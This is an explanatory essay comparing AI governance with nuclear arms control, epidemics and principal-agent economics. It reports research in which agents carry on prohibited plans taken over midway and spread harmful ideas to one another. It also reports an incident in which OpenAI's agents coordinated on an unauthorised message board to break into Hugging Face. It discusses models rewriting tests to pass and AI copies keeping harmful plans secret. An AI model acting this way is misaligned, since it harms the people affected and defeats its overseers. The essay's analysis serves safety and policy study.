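The IAEA helps countries use nuclear technology peacefully, sets safety standards and supports research. An AI agency could do similar work even if AI has little in common with uranium, as international bodies already do for aviation. But the IAEA also sends inspectors to check that countries with civilian nuclear programmes aren't diverting material to weapons, and the differences between AI and uranium are critical for that job.

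In June 2025, Lauren Kahn and Michael Horowitz rejected the model in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, published in AI Frontiers. They argued that AI is a general-purpose technology, is harder to keep from others, and has no equivalent of plutonium or enriched uranium. Advanced chips are only a partial equivalent, as the earlier comparison with uranium showed.

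A more serious difference is in which countries need to be inspected. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires countries without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards on their nuclear material. The five recognised nuclear powers accept inspections only voluntarily, and the IAEA doesn't inspect their arsenals. The most advanced AI projects are in the United States and China, the two countries most likely to demand the same exemption. An exact copy of the IAEA would therefore not require inspections in the countries that worry people most.

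The treaty's bargain might be easier to copy. Countries that gave up nuclear weapons got help with civilian nuclear power. Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", one of the proposals in Hatz's review, would similarly share the benefits of AI with countries that regulate it at home, and restrict exports to those that don't. This could attract countries that have no realistic hope of building the best models, but it offers less to the countries leading in AI.

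Several writers in the review also doubt that countries could agree on an AI agency without a shock like Hiroshima. The history only partly supports this view. The Baruch Plan failed the year after Hiroshima, while the IAEA opened in 1957 and the Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1968. Boudreaux and colleagues think the treaty became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both saw an advantage in stopping the further spread of nuclear weapons. If they are right, a shared fear of AI would do less to bring about an agreement than a shared interest in keeping it from others.

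The original nuclear system has not always worked either. North Korea expelled the inspectors in 2002 and tested a bomb in 2006. Perry World House says the system is now weakening. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor, and that year's review conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without agreement. Even so, Perry World House sees more promise in agreements on the use of AI in nuclear forces than in other areas of AI or nuclear policy, because concern about AI has already led to modest progress there.

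Altman has also suggested an AI version of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which regulates American nuclear plants. This is less demanding because a government can regulate its own companies without a rival's consent. Christopher David LaRoche and Ankit Panda, however, argue in the podcast episode *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (2026) that domestic rules are the harder and more urgent task.

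In nuclear safety, the operator must demonstrate that a risk is acceptably low, and some researchers want to apply this principle to AI. Governments could impose the same duty on AI companies, but the companies might not be able to meet it. Engineers can identify many of the ways in which a reactor might fail and estimate how often each will happen, but they understand the inner workings of an AI model much less well.

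### Inspections and secrets

Mauricio Baker is more optimistic about checking compliance than most of the writers Hatz reviewed. Baker based this view on the successes and failures of nuclear inspection, not on a general likeness between AI and nuclear weapons. Researchers can test it by building the methods for monitoring chips and seeing whether people can cheat them.

Another study in the review, by Alan Hickey, examines the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their intermediate-range ground-launched missiles. Because the treaty banned the whole class, any such missile an inspector found was a violation. But the same chips in the same building can train either a permitted AI model or a forbidden one. Hickey therefore recommends work on making permitted and restricted systems easier to tell apart.

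But better inspections can make an agreement harder to reach, because they reveal more about a country than whether it is cheating. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) illustrates this with the talks on banning nuclear tests in early 1963. Seismographs couldn't always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the two sides discussed visits to suspicious sites. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three a year, and the United States wanted seven. Later that year they signed a treaty that left out underground tests, the kind that most needed visits.

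No expert could have calculated the right number of inspections. If 70 tremors a year looked suspicious and inspectors chose among them at random, a single secret test would have had a 4 per cent chance of being inspected under the Soviet offer and a 10 per cent chance under the American one. Good intelligence would improve those odds but could not guarantee an inspection. As Daley puts it, each number was a political judgement about how much doubt a government should accept, and every extra inspection was also an opportunity to spy.

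Daley applies the same reasoning to a possible agreement between the United States and China. Each country would have to announce in advance any training run above a certain size. Data centres would keep records that are hard to falsify, and a joint office would compare the records with lists of chips and ask for access if something looked wrong. The agreement would only give each country warning of what the other was doing, without requiring either to stop.

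Even this modest agreement would expose valuable information. Records that prove what a data centre did could also reveal something about how a company trains its models. Withholding details leaves more room for doubt, which opponents at home can use to demand further checks. Better software for analysing the records would catch more cheating but also uncover more secrets. Daley's central claim is that solving one of these problems can worsen another.

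An AI agreement may be easier to verify than the test ban in one respect. Engineers could design chips that use cryptography to prove how they have been used without disclosing the details of the training, whereas test ban monitors could not change the earthquakes they had to tell apart from bombs. If such chips worked well enough for both governments to trust them, they would weaken the trade-off between assurance and secrecy, though Daley expects some uncertainty to remain.

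The trade-off is especially awkward for MAIM, whose supporters want rivals to be able to see and destroy each other's projects. A government that expects sabotage has a strong reason not to tell its rival where its chips are. Arnold adds that a spy who gets close enough to measure a project's progress may also be able to steal the work.

Daley calls the analogy between arms control and AI "methodological, not strategic". Arms control scholars know a lot about how to weigh the need to detect violations against the risk of exposing sensitive information, which is useful for AI. But some nuclear agreements depended on both sides accepting that they were roughly equal and vulnerable to each other. A country that expects a short lead in AI to become permanent would have no such reason to accept monitoring, however good the technology.

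How much inspection an agreement needs also depends on what it forbids. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose halting dangerous advances in AI while keeping today's safe applications available. A hidden project would damage that agreement much more than Daley's, since it could put the cheater ahead while everyone else had stopped advancing. Baker's optimism might therefore be justified for an exchange of warnings but misplaced for a ban.

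### A Manhattan Project for AI

In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a government programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, with the aim of "racing to and acquiring" advanced AI. In February 2025 the American energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons 2026) cites both as examples of how nuclear comparisons now shape American policy.

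The Manhattan Project shows that a government can speed up a technology by concentrating money and talent on it. In its peak year, it took about 0.4 per cent of American national income. But no company was building atomic bombs in 1942, so the project filled a gap. Today, private companies already spend heavily on advanced AI and compete for the people who can build it. We can't tell from the history of the bomb whether a government programme would combine their efforts or take staff and chips from projects that were already moving fast.

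The Manhattan Project also had an end point that everyone could recognise. The scientists knew they had succeeded when the first bomb exploded in New Mexico in July 1945. Advanced AI may arrive through a series of better models, with no agreement on which one counts as advanced, so a programme told to "acquire" it would have trouble knowing when to stop.

The commission's proposal assumes that it matters greatly who gets there first. The United States did get the bomb first, but its monopoly lasted only four years, and the country failed to turn its lead into international control. Supporters of a new project could answer that superintelligence would improve so quickly that a lead of even a few months would be decisive. They may be right, but the Manhattan Project isn't evidence for that claim about AI.

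Hendrycks and colleagues object that the proposal ignores what rivals would do. Neither Germany nor Japan could bomb Los Alamos, but China has missiles and skilled hackers, and a giant data centre is hard to hide. If China believed that the United States was about to gain permanent control, an openly announced race might provoke the sabotage that MAIM predicts. This objection is sound even if MAIM would not produce a stable peace, because an unstable sabotage campaign could still be dangerous.

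Gibbons thinks nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. She wants the American government to have more time to deal with the threats from advanced AI, whereas the commission wanted a programme dedicated to racing. She does find one part of the comparison useful. An American president can order a nuclear strike alone, and the head of an AI company can likewise decide alone to release a model that might eventually harm millions of people.

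Unlike a nuclear strike, which kills directly, the release of a model does harm later, when people misuse it. Gibbons quotes two experts in *Foreign Affairs* who say that nuclear weapons have "no comparable analog to the public release" of a powerful technology that anyone can use and improve. Secure control of the launch codes prevents an unauthorised strike, but once a company has released a model, its control over that decision does nothing to stop misuse.

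A government-run project might avoid that problem by keeping its models secret, as long as nobody stole them. But it could still leave one person, the president, in charge. Gibbons reports that most Americans are already uncomfortable with the president's sole authority over nuclear weapons, and that members of Congress have proposed limiting it.

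## Does AI risk behave like an epidemic?

People who expect AI to change the world suddenly often compare it to an epidemic. They may mean that fast growth is easy to miss in its early stages, that harm from AI will spread by itself from one victim to the next, or that governments should control AI as they control dangerous pathogens. Any of these claims could be true while the others are false.

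### How an epidemic grows and stops

The basic model of an epidemic sorts people into three groups: susceptible people, who can catch the disease; infected people, who can pass it on; and recovered people, who are immune. Let S, I and R be each group's share of the population. Every day:

- S falls by βSI, because an infection needs a susceptible person to meet an infected one.
- I rises by βSI and falls by γI, as some people catch the disease and others recover.
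- R rises by γI.

Here β measures how easily the disease passes between people, and γ measures how quickly infected people recover. The reproduction number is the average number of new infections that one infected person causes. When nobody is immune yet, it equals β/γ. Suppose it is 2.5, which is close to early estimates for Covid-19. One case leads to 2.5 new ones, those lead to about 6, and the tenth round brings about 9,500. If each round takes five days, ten rounds take less than two months.

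Growth slows as infected people meet more people who have already had the disease. Once only 40 per cent of the population is susceptible, each case causes 2.5 × 0.4 = 1 new case, and the number of infected people stops rising. Such a disease therefore can't cause an epidemic if 60 per cent of people are already immune, for example through vaccination. In general, the threshold is 1 − 1/R, where R is the reproduction number (2.5 here).

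If nobody is vaccinated, the disease infects far more than 60 per cent. At the peak, about 23 per cent of the population is infected at once, and these people go on infecting others while the epidemic declines. The share who eventually catch it, z, is the solution of

z = 1 − e^(−2.5z),

where e^(−2.5z) is the chance that a person escapes infection throughout. The answer is about 89 per cent.

The model assumes that people mix evenly, stay immune after infection and don't change their behaviour. But in 2020 people stayed at home, which lowered β. Even so, the model explains why an epidemic can look negligible for weeks and then overwhelm hospitals, and why it eventually runs out of people to infect.

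### Shumer's warning

Matt Shumer's essay comparing AI to Covid has had more than 80 million views, according to Wikipedia's article *Something Big Is Happening*. Shumer recalls that in February 2020 people who stockpiled toilet paper seemed odd, and that about three weeks later the whole world had changed. He thinks AI is now where Covid was that February. His main evidence is his own job, in which he describes an app to an AI model, leaves for four hours and comes back to a finished product.

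Shumer's comparison with the epidemic is only about timing, and his advice has little to do with viruses. He tells readers to spend an hour a day using the best paid models, build up savings and be careful about new debt. In February 2020 it made sense to avoid exposure to the virus, whereas he wants people to seek out AI.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, offers better evidence of fast growth than one man's working day. It measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The length is the time a skilled person would need, so it reflects the task's difficulty, not how long the model works (METR, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on mainly software tasks were doubling about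 every 3.6 months. Public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

Doubling every 3.6 months means 3.33 doublings a year, or about a tenfold increase. So if the trend holds, a government that delays its preparations by a year will face models that can complete tasks ten times as long, and a two-year delay would make that a hundred times. In one year, 27 hours would become 270, or nearly seven working weeks.

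| | An epidemic like the one above | The length of task AI can complete |
|---|---|---|
| What drives growth | Infected people infect others | Spending on chips and research, better methods, and AI's own help with research |
| Time to double | About 4 days | About 3.6 months |
| Time to grow tenfold | About 2 weeks | About a year |
| What stops growth | Too few people left to infect, or people avoiding contact | Shortages of money, chips, electricity, data or ideas |
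| Where the ceiling is | At most the whole population | Nobody knows |

An epidemic like this grows almost fiftyfold in the three weeks that Shumer remembers, while METR's trend rises by about 14 per cent. AI is therefore much less likely than Covid to surprise an attentive person within a month. But governments often need years to pass a law and staff an agency, so something that grows tenfold a year can still catch them unprepared.

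That is a sound argument for preparing early, but it relies on only two facts, that the epidemic was growing exponentially and that responding to it took a long time. An analogy with compound interest would support it equally well. The argument doesn't tell us what to prepare for, because a longer time horizon in one company's model doesn't spread by contagion to other companies' models, and a model that can do ten times as much work won't necessarily do ten times as much harm.

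### How solid is the trend?

A tenfold rise in infections always means ten times as many sick people, but a tenfold rise in an AI model's time horizon does not always mean the same improvement in ability. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks which take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks which take them 30. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outside the range of 2 to 30 minutes, equal multiples meant roughly equal steps in difficulty. Their result makes some of the early progress look less impressive, but they did not dispute that the growth has been exponential.

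The doubling time also seems fairly reliable. METR treats the time people need for each task as known exactly, although some of these times rest on a few attempts or an expert's guess. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for this uncertainty in several ways, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in each case. A 10 per cent error in the 3.6-month figure would put a year's growth between eightfold and thirteenfold. The time horizons themselves were much less certain, and one plausible kind of error could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

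METR's tasks are tidier than most real work, since a computer can usually check the answers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared METR's time-horizon trend with data OpenAI and Google have published on AI's work inside their companies. At an 80 per cent success rate, he estimated that METR's trend implied a horizon of 26.7 hours at the start of September. The companies' data implied about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google.

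The size of that gap depends partly on Naam's method, because he got the 26.7 hours by converting scores from a different index of AI capabilities. The growth rate matters more here. If AI could do only 12 minutes of real work but that figure rose tenfold a year, waiting would do just as much harm in relative terms. Naam reports that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. That is a better reason to doubt that a year's delay means a tenfold change in useful work, though four months of data from one company can't settle the question.

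In January 2026 the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR, guessed that the best time horizon on METR's benchmark would be 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, after a new model scored about 12 hours, Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that this guess was much too low. METR's November figure was 27 hours, close to the original guess, but METR had changed the tasks in between, so the two numbers aren't directly comparable. This is weak evidence that experts fail to anticipate exponential growth, and better evidence that the newest measurements are noisy.

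### Where the curve bends

In *AI Is Not Covid*, Coogan argued against Shumer that Covid infections followed a logistic curve, which starts like an exponential and then flattens. The curve had to flatten because there are only 8 billion people to infect. Coogan thinks AI has far more room to grow, but that people will experience its growth as a series of these S-shaped curves, with bottlenecks and time to adjust.

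That may be right, but the data so far don't show when the bottlenecks will slow the trend. METR says it doesn't fit a logistic curve because it has seen no sign of slowing, and because tiny changes in the early data would greatly change the predicted ceiling. An epidemiologist at least knows the size of the population, which limits how far a disease can spread. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post written when the trend had already reached about tenfold a year, predicted a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, on the grounds that companies had been rapidly increasing the share of their computing used for reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, which they can't do for long. METR's figure for November shows no slowdown yet.

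AI growth could also speed up as an epidemic does, because better AI may help researchers build better AI, just as more infected people cause more infections. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI itself was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. But a virus spreads without anybody's approval, whereas a company has to keep paying for chips and can decide not to train the next model.

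### What the critics got right

Several of Shumer's critics argued that AI spreads through society much more slowly than a virus. In *Fact checking AI claims*, Weeks (2026) noted that the bank Morgan Stanley took two years to take an AI assistant from pilot to full rollout, and cited a survey in which 56 per cent of companies investing in AI had seen no return. In *A response to Matt Shumer's AI Essay*, Pavón wrote that Covid spread regardless of human institutions, whereas AI has to get through markets, regulation and slow procurement before it has an effect.

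Pavón overstates the contrast, since border closures and lockdowns affected how fast Covid spread. But adoption is a critical difference when someone argues that everyone's job will change within weeks. Coogan made the same point with his friends: Covid could reach anyone, but patients still want the surgeon to hold the knife. One of his readers called AI a "reverse COVID" because people who work face to face with others have the least to worry about.

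Slow adoption offers less protection against deliberate harm. A bank has to satisfy its lawyers before it gives an AI model to its advisers, but a criminal who wants help breaking into computers doesn't. So Weeks's figures are a good reason to expect gradual job losses, but they are little help in predicting how soon somebody could misuse a more capable model.

Other critics objected to the essay's emotional effect. Chilson and Frazier (2026), replying to Shumer in *Fortune*, argued that opening with a pandemic that killed millions was bound to frighten people, and that fear pushes legislators to restrict a useful technology. They may be right about the effect, but a frightening comparison can still be accurate. Weeks made the more serious complaint that the comparison makes scepticism feel like "dangerous denial", because readers remember the people who dismissed Covid and were wrong.

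Shumer's choice of February 2020 biases the argument toward alarm, because that month is famous for warnings that came true. In June 2009 the World Health Organization declared a swine flu pandemic that turned out much milder than many had feared, and an essay that began "think back to June 2009" would have supported the opposite conclusion. To learn how often early alarm is justified, we would need to count the false alarms as well as the correct warnings.

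### Harm that copies itself

In an epidemic, each victim becomes a source of new infections. Most of the harm people fear from AI doesn't work this way. A swindler can use AI to send a million fraudulent emails, but the victims don't then send fraudulent emails themselves. The emails all come from the swindler, so the police can end the fraud by stopping him. Burglary isn't contagious either, although the experiments on metaphor described crime as a virus. Bank failures are closer to real contagion, because a failing bank can bring down others that lent to it.

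Epidemic equations apply almost literally to self-spreading software such as worms, which are programs that copy themselves from one computer to the next. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers* (2026) cites early work by Kephart and White, who modelled computer viruses as epidemics on a network and found that the viruses persist only above a threshold. As with a disease, the threshold depends on how often computers are in contact and how quickly people cure them.

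AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools and messages, can also pass harmful instructions to one another. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, adapted the epidemic model to them. An agent is susceptible until it receives a harmful plan, exposed once it has received one, infected if it acts on the plan or passes it on, and recovered when it stops or an operator resets it. In the simplest case the reproduction number is

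d × q,

where d is the number of other agents that an infected agent reaches before it recovers, and q is the chance that each of them adopts the plan. If d is 5 and q is 40 per cent, the number is 2 and the plan can spread. If d is 1, even a q of 95 per cent leaves it below 1, and every chain eventually dies out.

Wu and colleagues then tested how readily agents adopt a harmful plan that appears to be work already in progress. Across 20 scenarios, four AI systems took the prohibited action in 0 to 5 per cent of ordinary tasks, but in 40 to 95 per cent of tasks that they took over partway through such a plan. So an agent that almost never starts a harmful plan may readily continue one, and testing agents one at a time could miss this. Wu and colleagues supplied the harmful plans themselves and didn't measure d, so their results don't show a self-sustaining outbreak and can't be used to calculate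 a reproduction number.

A cluster of cases doesn't prove contagion, even when the agents were in contact. Wu and colleagues describe an intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which OpenAI's agents exchanged information on an unauthorised message board. Investigators from METR and the research group Redwood counted about 1,200 participants, about 700 of which took part in the attack. Agents may have told one another where the board was, but they may also have found it independently or through their tasks. Epidemiologists face the same question when 50 wedding guests fall ill, because the guests may have infected one another or all eaten the same contaminated fish.

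*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) measures spread more directly. In its experiments, each agent infected early on infected 1.3 to 2.1 others on average, depending on the model. By the formula above, making 23 to 52 per cent of the agents immune would stop such an infection from spreading widely, if the agents mixed evenly. They probably wouldn't, because a few agents did most of the spreading, as a few people did with Covid. When spread is that uneven, many outbreaks die out by chance and a few become very large.

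The equations can also fit without predicting the familiar outcome, in which the infection burns out. Wu and colleagues note that a recovered agent has no lasting immunity, because an operator who resets it also makes it susceptible again. In a model without immunity, an infection with a reproduction number of 2.5 settles at a level where 60 per cent of the population is infected at any time, whereas with lasting immunity it would burn out after reaching 89 per cent.

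*AgentWorm* (2026) applies a model of this kind to agents that each contact five others per round. If 40 per cent of contacts lead to infection and operators reset 5 per cent of infected agents per round, about 95 per cent of agents end up infected. The same formula implies that resetting half of the infected agents each round would lower that share to about 37 per cent, and that eliminating the infection would require resetting about two thirds. These are calculations from measured infection rates, and nobody has observed such an outbreak among deployed agents.

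### Is patching like vaccination?

Engineers who patch a flaw in a computer's software remove that computer from the susceptible group, as doctors remove a patient by vaccinating them. If engineers patch enough computers, a worm that exploits the flaw can't spread far, which also protects some unpatched computers.

Something similar works on AI agents. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied ideas that spread because the agents that adopt them persuade others. In one experiment, six agents were meant to write software together, and one had instructions to promote a cause. Some groups neglected their code to work on saving whales. Harmful ideas, such as the supremacy of AI over people, spread less well than harmless ones, and newer, more capable models tended to resist them. Adding a short warning about self-spreading ideas to an agent's instructions made it almost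 completely immune.

That is a better vaccine than doctors usually have, because it costs almost nothing and a company can give it to every copy of an agent at once. Papadopoulos and colleagues consider the danger real but currently limited, though they expect larger networks of agents to give more infectious ideas a chance to develop.

The comparison with vaccination is weaker in other respects. A patch helps only if people install it. In May 2017 the WannaCry worm infected more than 200,000 computers, even though Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw two months earlier. Copies of the same software share the same flaws, whereas people's immune systems differ, so one flaw can make a whole population of computers susceptible overnight. For the same reason, a good patch works equally well on every copy.

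Herd immunity protects unvaccinated people because a virus can reach them only through other people, and those around them are immune. The critical difference is that a human attacker can search the internet for the one hospital that hasn't installed a patch and break into it directly, even if every other hospital has installed it. The 60 per cent threshold is therefore a sensible target against a worm that spreads blindly, but it doesn't protect anyone an attacker has singled out.

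### Should AI be governed like dangerous pathogens?

Rules for handling pathogens have already influenced AI policy. Laboratories that handle microbes work at one of four biosafety levels, and those that study Ebola must use the strictest. Anthropic loosely based the "AI Safety Levels" in its 2023 safety policy on this system, so that more dangerous models would need stronger protections.

David Manheim, a policy researcher, thinks such comparisons do more harm than good. Manheim, in *Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk*, set out three differences, at a time when the European Union's AI Act was still new:

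| | Pathogens | AI |
|---|---|---|
| What they can attack | Mainly bodies, which change little and have evolved defences | Computers, infrastructure, the economy, politics and bodies too |
| Ways to reduce the harm | Large health budgets, decades of work on laboratory accidents, a ban on biological weapons | Mostly theoretical, with a few thousand people working on them |
| Standards | Clear rules on reporting disease and handling microbes | No agreement on what to report, and nobody to report it to |

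Readers disputed the first row. One noted that pathogens can attack crops and ecosystems as well as people. Another, who had studied immunology, doubted that anyone in the field would call it well understood, and said that only tests and trials can show whether a new vaccine might trigger an autoimmune reaction. Manheim replied that medicine was still far ahead, because researchers know which trials would answer that question, whereas nobody can confirm that an AI system is safe before people start using it.

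His reply identifies a difference that is critical to the comparison with biosafety levels. A laboratory can usually choose the right level because scientists have identified the microbe and know from past infections what it does. An AI developer has to assign a level to a new model using tests that may miss what it can do. Matching protection to danger is still a good principle, but the record of biosafety is no evidence that AI developers can measure the danger.

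The other two rows mostly describe how much people have done so far. The lack of rules for reporting AI accidents is, if anything, a reason to write them, not evidence that they would fail. The European Union has since required developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents. Reporting an outbreak is useful because the same pathogen may soon reach other places, and reporting a flaw in an AI model is useful for a similar reason, since other people are using copies of the model.

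Manheim's section on standards includes one difference between biology and AI that new regulation would not remove. Scientists who work with pathogens tend to accept safety rules partly because the rules protect them, as the first person to catch an escaped virus is often the one handling it. A researcher who skips a safety test on an AI model is in no more danger than anybody else. Voluntary rules are therefore likely to work less well for AI, and a government that copied them from biology might need to add inspections and fines.

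The most persistent critic in the comments, who signed as Steve, objected to weighing similarities against differences. He said it was meaningless to ask whether he and Manheim were more alike than different, since they are nearly identical in a conversation about the heart and blood vessels but probably aren't in one about films. A difference between two subjects can invalidate a particular inference from one to the other, but it can't make them unlike in general.

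Another commenter thought Manheim had shown that the comparison was extremely helpful, because readers learn about AI by seeing where it differs from biology. That describes the essay fairly, and Hatz found some writers using nuclear history in the same way. But a list of differences is useful only to someone who checks each one against a conclusion. Manheim defended his essay by saying that people weren't doing this checking, that he kept hearing careless comparisons, and that he wasn't worried about careful readers.

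When pressed further, Manheim said he had no objection to saying that AI progress is exponential and that Covid taught us to intervene early, but he strongly opposed saying that AI "needs to be regulated the way biological pathogens are". He had also offered to change the title so that it called biorisk misleading only "as a General Analogy", which Steve considered an improvement. By the end they disagreed mostly about wording, since both accepted comparisons that state a specific reason and neither defended copying a whole system of rules.

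## What do companies, markets and financial crises tell us about AI?

Unlike viruses, companies have goals and can respond to fines and bonuses. Economists and regulators have long studied how to control organisations that know more about their own business than outsiders do. Writers on AI have drawn on that experience by comparing AI systems to companies and hired agents, the wealth AI may create to oil, and the dangers of AI to a banking crisis.

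### Companies that pursue the wrong goal

In 2017 Elon Musk described an AI given the job of picking strawberries that keeps improving itself and ends up covering the Earth in strawberry fields, at humanity's expense. In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, the science fiction writer Ted Chiang (2017) argued that technology companies already pursue growth just as single-mindedly, because they lack insight, the ability to ask whether a goal is worth pursuing.

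A company can pursue profit harder than the people who work there would like. Investors replace managers who miss their targets, and competitors take customers from firms that hold back. Training does something similar to an AI model, because it strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. In both cases people use a measurable result as a proxy for what they want, and may get that result without getting what they wanted.

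The American bank Wells Fargo pressed its staff to sell each customer as many accounts as possible. Staff responded by opening accounts that customers hadn't asked for, perhaps 3.5 million by the bank's later estimate. An AI model that has to make a program pass its tests can do much the same thing by rewriting the tests.

Ajeya Cotra used the comparison with companies more narrowly on the 80,000 Hours podcast. She observed that a company consists of people, yet often pursues something other than a simple average of what those people want. So a system can end up with a goal that nobody in it chose. A single example shows that this is possible, but we can't infer from companies how often it will happen to AI models, which get their goals differently.

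In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, Chiang drew almost the opposite lesson. He thought that billionaires feared a ruthless AI because they had run ruthless companies, and that companies were the real danger. The blogger Scott Alexander replied in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018) that fusion power plants would resemble stars, yet nobody concludes that stars are the real fusion plants and that engineers will never build one. Alexander is right. A billionaire's psychology may explain his belief, but it isn't evidence that the belief is false. Chiang also called it ironic that people hope to make AI "friendly" when society has failed to teach companies ethics. If society has failed at that, we should worry more about AI.

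A company's human parts make a critical difference. Suppose a company plans something harmful that 20 employees need to know about, and each has a 5 per cent chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody does is 0.95 multiplied by itself 20 times, or about 36 per cent. If 20 copies of one AI model do the work instead, they will tend to make the same choice, so the chance of secrecy could be close to 95 per cent. (By the same reasoning, a model that reliably refused would stop the plan altogether.)

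Employees do not always stop a company from doing wrong. Wells Fargo dismissed about 5,300 people over the false accounts. But one employee can be enough to check a company. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a Facebook employee, gave the company's internal research to regulators and journalists. Companies also act only as fast as people can meet and make decisions, and they need people to do the work.

Human staff may be a large part of what has kept powerful companies in check. If so, the fact that society has lived with such companies for centuries doesn't show that it can live with powerful AI, though some people find the comparison reassuring. A company that handed most of its work to AI would lose that check too.

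### An agent you can't watch

Human staff also have their own interests. Economists commonly analyse the trouble this causes as a principal-agent problem, in which a principal, such as the owner of a business, needs an agent to do something but can't fully observe what the agent does.

Suppose an owner's project earns 100 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. It succeeds 80 per cent of the time if the manager works hard and 40 per cent of the time otherwise. The manager dislikes hard work as much as losing 10. If the owner can see how hard the manager works, she pays 10 for hard work and keeps 80 − 10 = 70 on average.

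If she can see only the result, she has to offer a bonus, b, for success. The manager will work hard only if

0.8b − 10 ≥ 0.4b, which means that b must be at least 25.

That bonus costs her 0.8 × 25 = 20 on average, so she keeps 60. The manager gets 10 more than the effort cost, and economists call this extra an agency rent.

The rent grows when results are weaker evidence of effort. If the project would succeed 60 per cent of the time without hard work, the bonus has to be 50, which costs 40 on average and leaves the owner with 40. She does better to pay nothing, accept slack work and keep 60. The manager then earns no rent, but also doesn't work hard, even though hard work would have produced 20 at a cost of 10.

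The economist Robin Hanson thinks that research on agency problems should make people less afraid of AI. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had warned that AI would pursue goals that are easy to measure, such as profit or a low number of complaints about crime, until people could no longer influence where society was going. In his reply, *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, Hanson (2019) took this to mean that agency problems would become so bad that people would be worse off than without AI. He knew of nothing in the very large literature on these problems to support that. Economists have found that agents are harder to control when their actions are hidden or results are noisy, but not when they are more intelligent. Their models usually assume that agents reason perfectly, and the rents those agents earn are still modest.

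Hanson asked readers to imagine a twelve-year-old king or queen who needs help to run a kingdom, and doubted that more capable advisers would make the child worse off. Edward V of England was twelve when he came to the throne in April 1483, and his uncle Richard, an experienced soldier and administrator, became his protector. By July Richard was king, and nobody saw Edward again after that summer. This suggests that a child monarch's safety depended on whether anyone could stop a disloyal adviser. It doesn't refute Hanson, who was talking about averages, and several other child monarchs grew up to rule.

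Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote *Racing to the Precipice*, made this objection in *And the AI would have got away with it too*. He argued that agents betray their principals when they can get away with it, so Hanson's reassurance holds only if institutions or rivals can keep AI in check.

### What the economists' models leave out

For *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, Carlier and Davidson (2020) searched that literature and consulted economists who work on contracts. They concluded that the literature doesn't contradict Christiano but provides little evidence about whether he is right.

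Christiano told them that his story doesn't require unusual rents, because AI systems could earn ordinary ones, build up influence and use it against people later. The models measure only what an agent earns, so the agency rent in the example would still be 10 if the manager spent the money on a gun and shot the owner.

We also can't use most of the models to assess the danger of an accident, in which an AI does something disastrous that its designers never thought of. Most models assume that the principal knows every action the agent could take, just as the owner in the example knows that the manager can either work hard or slack. That assumption rules out this kind of accident. An economist could add a catastrophic action that the owner doesn't know about, but the catastrophe would then follow directly from adding it, and we still wouldn't know how likely it is.

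Hanson replied in the comments that he had claimed only that the burden of argument lies with people who think AI is radically different. He also complained that critics can accuse any theory of depending on its assumptions. Supply and demand, he pointed out, is a useful model even though its conclusions follow easily. This is a fair defence of simple models, but Carlier and Davidson had identified particular assumptions that are false in the scenarios people fear.

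They also found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. Economists usually assume that both are equally capable, or study a clever firm that exploits a naive customer. So Hanson is right that the literature hasn't found that more capable agents are a bigger problem, but hardly anyone has studied the case that matters for AI.

| Assumption in the standard model | What it does for the principal | Does it hold for advanced AI? |
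|---|---|---|
| Courts can enforce the contract | Stops the agent from simply taking the money | Only while people, or other AI systems, can overpower the AI |
| The principal knows everything the agent could do | Lets her plan for every action | No, if the AI finds actions its developers missed |
| The principal reasons as well as the agent | Lets her predict how it will respond | No, if the AI is much abler than people |
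| What the agent does with its earnings doesn't matter | Makes the rent a full measure of her loss | No, if the AI uses its gains to acquire power |

Carlier and Davidson thought the first assumption might often hold, because people who couldn't enforce contracts with AI would promptly stop using it. One reader doubted this. The doubt is supported by what happened in 2026, when customers kept using AI agents after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, though the break-in wasn't really a breach of contract with those customers.

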